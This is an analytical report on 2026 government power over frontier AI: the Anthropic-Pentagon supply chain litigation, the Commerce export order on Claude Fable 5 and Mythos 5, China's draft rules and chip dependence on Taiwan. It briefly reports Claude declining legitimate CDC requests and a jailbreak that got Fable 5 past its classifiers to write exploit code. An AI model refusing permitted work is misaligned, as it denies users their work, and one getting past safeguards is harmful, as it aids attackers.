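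The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards nationalisation: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Only the late discovery would be direct evidence that lighter oversight had failed. A Chinese breakthrough might even make it riskier to disrupt American labs.

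An allied public-private partnership would go further than licensing. Belfield proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies share the cost of a large computing centre on American soil, with American agencies in charge of security. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and to which allied countries contribute money and work. The programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

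Belfield ranks the partnership above private and national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse. It ranks second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, so the number of first places is weak evidence that the partnership is the best option. Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions, so the allies' main influence would be their ability to withdraw money, chips and equipment.

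Forethought has considered stronger limits. Its *AGI and World Government* favours a project run by a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement with fixed voting shares. Other countries would receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project would not threaten their sovereignty. *An international project to develop AGI*, a Forethought working note by the philosopher Will MacAskill, includes a draft treaty in plain English.

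Belfield would start with a pilot and eventually bring the remaining private projects into the partnership. The full partnership would have many of the dangers of a national monopoly, and an alliance that controlled most advanced chip production might frighten China even more than an American project would. A pilot alongside private labs would be much milder, and it would let governments find out whether they could recruit researchers and keep secrets while those labs still existed.

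## Who sets the terms of military use

A government that leaves frontier AI in private hands has to buy it, and the seller may want to limit how it is used. In 2026, Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over such limits. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department then used two different laws to designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. One court has struck down one of the designations, and another has upheld the other.

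### From a contract term to a ban

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed work such as offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. At first, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

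In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, in which case a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

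Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy in January 2026, when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. When he met Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

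The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from buying Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

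Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### "An adversary" and "any person"

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Congress passed the older one, now Section 3252 of Title 10, because it feared that a global supply chain for information technology exposed military systems to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from certain national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to agencies across the government. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the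 D.C. Circuit, can review the use of Section 4713. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found just one publicly reported use of either power before the Anthropic case, and that was in September 2025.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
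| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Can open insistence on a contract term count? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | A later one was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Section 3252 concerns covert attacks, while Anthropic had stated its position openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking difficult questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. It had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures it had considered, but in its letters it said only that none was available. Its own rules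 also called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had no hostile motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the definition in Section 4713 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) gives the dictionary definitions behind this reading. "Manipulate" means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" means "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, Anthropic could manipulate the product and deny the military a function, because it trains Claude to behave in certain ways and limits its use by contract. CCIA, a technology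 trade association that supported Anthropic in court, thinks the reading is far too broad.

Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252. Both rulings can be right about their own statutes, because Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" while the other statute refers to a "person", a term that includes companies that are not adversaries.

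But "any person" specifies only whose conduct counts. Congress could have meant to cover everyone, but only for hidden, hostile acts, as Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent. When a list of specific acts ends in a general phrase, courts often interpret that phrase in light of the acts before it. Sabotage and the malicious addition of functions are both underhand, so Henderson read "otherwise manipulate" as requiring deception too. A point in the majority's favour is that Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one item in the list.

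Henderson's strongest argument was that, on the majority's reading, a contractor is already a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. A software licence that limits the number of users might count as such a restriction. The Pentagon must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available, but the majority applied that requirement leniently. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

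### Disagreements about the same events

Both courts accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but they disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the advocacy was a substantial reason, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. The wording of the two statutes cannot explain this disagreement about free speech.

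The timing fits both explanations, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. The best evidence for retaliation is Michael's assessment, which lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The two limits had also been in place for about two years without any recorded security concern. The government's best evidence is the meeting of 24 February, when Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term before Amodei had refused it. By then, however, newspapers had already reported the dispute.

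The courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin was reviewing Trump's order to every agency, Hegseth's commercial boycott and the Section 3252 designation. Those measures reached far beyond military software, which made a security motive harder to believe. The D.C. Circuit was deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own supply chain, which was much closer to the contract dispute.

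The courts also drew different conclusions from the technical evidence. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The company showed that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped relying on that claim. The government still worried that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The D.C. Circuit thought the worry reasonable because the military would need new versions and could not keep using outdated ones.

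The majority could also point to a real case from 2025, when Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model instead of the version for national security customers, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The incident shows that trained safeguards can obstruct a legitimate user, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would obstruct one on purpose.

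### The position in December 2026

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The September ruling left that designation in force. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the Section 3252 designation, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

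Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later. They argued that announcing a decision and supplying the reasons afterwards is a hallmark of pretext, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that the government could lose access to Mythos if it excludes Anthropic.

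On 18 November, the administration asked the court to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had been made public by early December.

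For contractors, the ban is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, a contractor may not use Claude to perform a Pentagon contract once officials have applied the exclusion to that contract, but may generally use Claude for unrelated work. It is less clear how far the Pentagon will go. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) noted on 19 October that the department had still not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly. The department had also suggested that the ban covered some systems even when a company was not using them for contract work, which Steptoe thinks may go beyond what the law allows.

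### Refusing, excluding and punishing

The dispute combines the claims that a government may choose another supplier, that it may stop its contractors from using a product, and that it may punish a supplier for its views. Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others.

Everyone in the litigation agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. Officials also had a good reason to want "all lawful uses", since elected officials and the courts already set limits on the armed forces, and Amodei was not elected. A military that relied on dozens of software companies would struggle to operate if each had its own list of forbidden missions. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit made a similar point when it left the balancing of risks to the president and the secretary.

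Anthropic's best reply is that a developer knows where its product is unreliable, and that refusing to supply something is different from commanding the army. It also had grounds to think the law had fallen behind the technology. These arguments justify Anthropic's freedom to refuse, and the Pentagon's need for flexibility does not oblige a company to sell. But the Pentagon is also free to reject Anthropic's terms.

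If a missile maker reserved the right to approve every target, the Pentagon should buy other missiles, because a commander cannot wait for a company's permission in the middle of a battle. It could also forbid other contractors from fitting the missile to their aircraft, because the company could veto its targets there too. It would have no similar reason to stop those contractors from buying the company's office heaters. An article by the company's chief executive calling for stricter targeting rules would not make the missile less reliable.

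The government has much less reason to act against a supplier that only declines to sell. The Pentagon can buy elsewhere and has nothing to remove from its systems. It might reasonably bar contractors from using the product if they had obtained it some other way and the supplier could still interfere with it. Otherwise, a ban would serve mainly to pressure the supplier to sell. If the country urgently needed the product, using the Defense Production Act would be more honest, because officials would have to defend the order as compulsion. Punishing companies for refusing would leave them no safe way to turn down a government contract.

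Anthropic resembled each of these suppliers in some respects. Its limits covered two broad categories of use and gave it no say over individual targets. But Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call in real time if it wanted an exception. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. A commander might reasonably hesitate to depend on such a supplier, even one that had never stopped an operation.

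Once Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, Anthropic was closer to a company that declines to sell. But ending Anthropic's contract would not have removed Claude from other companies' products. That is the best argument for the Pentagon doing more than changing suppliers, and it supports barring contractors from using Claude in military operations.

The Pentagon probably didn't need a supply chain designation to stop contractors from using Claude to write military software. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told Lin's court that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude this way under a general licence, and that the Pentagon could separately instruct contractors not to. Writing that instruction into the relevant contracts would have been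 milder than publicly naming Anthropic a national security risk.

Neither court accepted that a government may punish a supplier for its views. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon because it found that the Pentagon had not done so. The commercial boycott is the hardest measure to explain as anything other than such punishment, since it covered business unrelated to the military and the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for it. At a hearing before Lin, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

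Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed out that the company kept growing that spring. Lin gave this little weight because her preliminary injunction had blocked most of the measures by then, so the growth was weak evidence of what the boycott would have done. Even a threat that a court later blocks may lead other companies to keep their objections private.

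### Whether a supplier can be both essential and a risk

On 24 February Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic either as essential to national defence or as a danger to it. Lin saw these threats as inconsistent. If Claude endangers military systems, it seems odd to force Anthropic to supply more of it.

The government's best answer is that an unreliable supplier is more dangerous when the Pentagon depends on it. On this view, the Pentagon could escape Anthropic's limits either by compelling the company to supply Claude without them or by ending its dependence on Claude. The six-month transition also makes sense on this view, because removing an important tool overnight could cause the disruption that officials wanted to avoid.

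This answer works well if the danger was that Anthropic would enforce its contract, but badly if the danger was sabotage. Officials who feared that a company would secretly corrupt its models would have little reason to trust its signature. Yet Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic could avoid the designation by signing, and Michael was still working on a deal the day after the designation. The government later told Lin that the risk of secret changes existed whatever the contract allowed, in which case signing would not have removed it.

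The government's later interest in Mythos raises the same difficulty. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model in the spring. Officials could reasonably decide that Mythos was worth the risk for finding software flaws but that Claude was too risky for combat. The D.C. Circuit excused Hegseth from making this kind of inquiry into particular uses.

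The four conditions support part of what the Pentagon did. A model that might refuse a lawful task during combat is a grave enough problem, and Anthropic was unwilling to remove its limits. The Pentagon could use other suppliers instead, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed. The designation does much worse on the fourth condition, because Lin found nothing in the record to show that officials had seriously considered ending the contract and restricting contractors' use of Claude by ordinary means. Officials allowed up to 180 days for the removal of Claude, so they had time to try these measures, even though they could argue that active military operations required them to act quickly.

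## Whether a government may withdraw a released model

The Pentagon's designation restricted where one customer and its suppliers could use Claude. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further, ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone three days after releasing them, which was possible only because it had not published their weights.

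### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive security work.

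Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of Amazon's report, and on the afternoon of 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the order.

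Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The National Security Agency, which had been using the latest Mythos model, was among those affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

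In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws. In later tests, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 also found the flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the code that exploited one. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous tasks. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release anything. It accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

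David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser on AI, gave a very different account, which Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but it named other models that it said could do the same things, so officials could check its claim.

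Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending the order after 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the second letter, and Anthropic confirmed the decision the same day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. According to DW, Lutnick justified lifting the order more broadly, citing Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke those promises. An emergency order about one jailbreak had therefore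 given the government some influence over future models.

### When answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department usually controls exports through a published list of products and technologies. It can act more quickly by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies the company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

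Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the first ground some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using that ground against every foreign person in every country (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

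The order also relied on the idea of a deemed export. If an American company releases controlled technology to a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada, even though nothing has crossed the border. Giving the engineer a file of model weights would probably count. It is much less clear that Anthropic releases any technology when the engineer types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer.

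Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model is not an export. The Commerce Department has traditionally understood a release as the transfer of something that reveals the technology, such as source code. It explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. Mayer Brown adds that the department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that all three are still on its website.

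The government could reply that users can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek do this to Claude. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, giving users access to it might amount to releasing it gradually.

The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people can hardly read. The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from object code to source code. By the essay's reasoning, giving someone access to a model should likewise not count as a release just because they could distill it.

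The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be a much more practical way to copy a valuable product. But distillation takes a great many answers, so it is a better argument for limiting bulk use than for treating every question as an export. Distillation also has little to do with Amazon's report, which was about hacking.

Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare three days after the order, separated three things that the government might be trying to control.

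| What the government controls | Whom the control would affect | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with them, but not ordinary users | Best, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Arguable, if an answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Doubtful, because remote use of software has not traditionally been an export |

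The theory about dangerous answers comes closest to what officials feared, since working attack code might well count as controlled technology. But most of Fable's answers had nothing to do with hacking. To justify banning all of them, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disagreed about. Lutnick also directed the order at the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

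Rozenshtein thought that the order, unlike the Pentagon's designation, had a plausible legal framework, but that the facts were unclear. He noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked the power to control remote use, though Congress sometimes passes a law only to remove doubt. The Harvard essay's reading is stronger for ordinary users. The government has a much better case for controlling which foreign employees can handle the weights.

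No court settled the question before the order ended. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it on 23 June, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a judge to block. The Commerce Department could try the same legal theory again.

### Whether a narrower order would have worked

The threat was serious enough to investigate. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and on 12 June officials could not be sure how much of that ability a jailbreak of Fable 5 might expose. The case for keeping the order was much weaker if older models gave attackers the same help, because those models stayed on sale. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities.

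Whether private action had failed depends on what happened before the letter. If Sacks was right, Anthropic had refused to fix a problem that could harm many people outside the company. But Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether officials had first requested a voluntary fix and given the company time to make one, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard.

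The government could help with a repair, because CAISI was able to test whether it worked. But Rozenshtein warned that the order could also hinder the repair, since barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix them.

The order fails the fourth condition most clearly. Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic had already deliberately given the organisations using Mythos 5 a version with fewer safeguards, so the jailbreak was no reason to take it away. Lutnick could have suspended Fable 5 alone. He could also have exempted the vetted organisations and Anthropic's staff from the start, since he did so two weeks later. An even milder option was to have Anthropic send every security-related request to an older model until it had a fix. Fable 5 already sent the requests its classifiers blocked to Claude Opus 4.8.

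A ban on use by Chinese and Russian military intelligence would have matched the regulation better but achieved little, since spies do not give their real nationality when they open an account. Nationality also has little to do with the danger of a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use one just as easily. The order stopped American criminals only because Anthropic could not obey it without cutting off all users.

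The best defence of the order is that officials had no time to design exemptions while a possible cyber weapon was available to hundreds of millions of people. That would justify a pause of a few days. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and from then on officials should have been able to narrow the order. A law could allow an emergency stop that expires after, say, 72 hours unless officials give their reasons in writing. For longer restrictions, Mayer Brown suggests publishing a control with technical thresholds, so every developer would know which abilities worry the government.

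### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government took a gentler approach to OpenAI. While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. Sam Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

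OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July.

The delay was much less disruptive than the order against Anthropic, because no products or security teams yet depended on GPT-5.6. It also gave officials time to test the model before the public could use it. When the dangers are uncertain, a delay meets the fourth condition far better than a recall.

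Its weakness was that nobody took responsibility for the decision. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received permission, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. This accurately described the June executive order on voluntary reviews. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, so it had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

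Legion LegalTech could at least challenge Lutnick's order in court, an option that customers waiting for GPT-5.6 lacked because there was no order. Informal pressure did less damage here, but it probably worked as well as it did because officials had just used formal power against a competitor.

### China's draft rules

China has proposed a much more formal system. On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a plan to add 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six that companies could not export and 17 that would need a licence. A model's core technology, including its weights (also called parameters) and source code, could need a licence if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's leaders. The outright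 bans would cover models trained on the most sensitive category of Chinese data and some automated hacking tools.

The draft excludes the use of a model through a programming interface, website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Installing a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export. China would draw the line roughly where the Harvard essay does, between handing over the technology and using it to answer questions. Even if the rules strictly controlled its weights, a Chinese company could keep serving foreign customers from servers in China.

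Companies could read the thresholds and comment on them until 15 November, while Anthropic had no such opportunity before Lutnick's order. Exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies on the day the draft appeared. Published rules can still leave officials a good deal of discretion, and the commerce ministry can demand registration in other cases just by notifying a company. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the export limits as a proposal, so nobody yet knows how strictly China would apply them.

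China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Those aims fit the ban on hacking tools well, but they don't explain why the same package would restrict exports of solar technology. A consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that China has a growing lead in the industries it chose. China may be protecting its companies' advantages as well as its security.

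### What allies can do about their dependence

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning or any remedy under their contracts. They argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence, and that a country without its own frontier developer can lose access within days because of a decision in Washington or Beijing. A foreign electricity company halfway through checking its software for flaws would have had to stop or continue with a weaker model.

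Allies also had to wait longer for Mythos 5. When Lutnick ended the licence requirement on 30 June, Anthropic had restored the model only to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about partners abroad.

The immediate harm was probably limited. Anthropic's older models stayed online, and Woodward and Rogoyski say the danger will grow with the models' abilities. But few countries could end their dependence by building their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power that developers use for such models, and the cost of keeping up at least doubles every year.

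Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper protections, including negotiated guarantees of access, pooled regional computing and running models on domestic machines. A guarantee with a notice period would have helped in June. But the US government would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, when its allies would most need the models.

Open-weight models offer firmer protection, because nobody can switch off a copy that a country runs on its own computers. Many of the best ones are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the size threshold in China's draft export controls, but the draft would not cover technology a company had already made public. The commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, but the government could later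 stop granting them. Allies would keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get the next ones, and an old model becomes less useful for defence as attackers move to newer ones.

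## Why concentrated chip production is treated as a security risk

America's allies can lose access to its best AI models overnight, and the companies that make those models are similarly vulnerable because they depend on chips that TSMC makes mostly in Taiwan, which China claims. Officials worry that chip buyers could lose their supply, or that someone could use this dependence to coerce them.

Loss of supply and coercion are separate dangers. A war, blockade or earthquake could cut off chip buyers by stopping factories or ships, whether or not anyone meant to harm them. Coercion happens when whoever controls the supply threatens to withhold it unless the buyers or their government give way.

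A second factory elsewhere in Taiwan would help after an earthquake but not during a blockade, while a factory in Arizona would help in both cases. But an Arizona factory owned by TSMC would still rely on the company's research and engineers in Taiwan, so whoever controlled the island would have some influence over its operations.

The security debate is mostly about China, and earthquakes are a smaller worry. After Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years, in April 2024, TSMC said that more than 70% of its factory equipment was working again within ten hours.

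### How a chokepoint becomes a weapon

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the main theory of coercion through chokepoints. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

Businesses usually create these positions without intending to. A large supplier often has lower costs and learns more from its customers, so new customers choose it too. Farrell and Newman cite SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange payments. About 500 firms used it in 1977, and some 11,000 financial institutions did by 2016. A government with power over such a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

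To do this, a state needs legal or physical authority over the hub and institutions that can use that authority. The United States has a Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions. The European Union had no equivalent, so it could use SWIFT against a country only when all its members agreed. If several countries share the hubs, their governments have to work together. The theory doesn't apply to markets with many interchangeable suppliers, such as oil.

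In the chip industry, Taiwan has authority over TSMC, the Netherlands over ASML, and the United States over Nvidia and most of the design software. China has authority over none of these. It could stop Taiwan's exports by force, but to choose which countries get chips, it would need to control the island and keep the factories running. A blockade would give it cruder leverage, because it could offer to lift it in return for concessions. For now, the theory describes American power over chips better than Chinese power.

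Farrell and Newman also expected states to build alternatives once others used a chokepoint against them. After the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its suppliers in 2018, China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

"Weaponized Interdependence" uses case studies from finance and the internet. Chips differ from both because a chip factory is useful to its country even if nobody else builds one, whereas a rival to SWIFT is worth little until many banks join it. A rich government can therefore reduce its dependence on foreign chips without persuading other countries to switch, although this may take many years and a great deal of money.

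### How much still depends on Taiwan

The New York Times reported on 4 December 2026 that TSMC's Arizona site had not yet done much to reduce American companies' dependence on Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. President Trump attended the groundbreaking for the company's fifth factory there the same day. The Times relied mainly on Handel Jones, who runs the research firm International Business Strategies and has followed the industry for more than 35 years.

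| | Arizona | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month, by Jones's estimate | About 30,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Most advanced process in use | 4 nanometres | 2 nanometres |
| Expected by the third quarter of 2027 | 3 nanometres | 1.6 nanometres |
| TSMC's advanced packaging | None yet | Most of it |

Jones put Arizona's share of TSMC's supply at 10–12%. That figure matches Arizona's wafer output divided by Taiwan's output of advanced wafers, so it seems to leave out the older kinds of chip that TSMC also makes. Arizona was about two generations behind Taiwan, and by the schedule in the table it will still be two behind when its second factory opens.

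TSMC says that the proportion of usable chips in Arizona matches that in Taiwan, so poor workmanship does not explain the gap. The Arizona plant can also make Nvidia's Blackwell. Each wafer holds just over 60 Blackwell pieces of silicon, and a finished chip needs two. If Apple, AMD and the other customers gave up their production slots, 30,000 wafers a month would be enough for roughly 900,000 Blackwell chips, before counting defects. Arizona might therefore matter more to AI in an emergency than its share of wafers suggests. But Nvidia has moved on to a newer chip, Rubin, which TSMC makes only in Taiwan.

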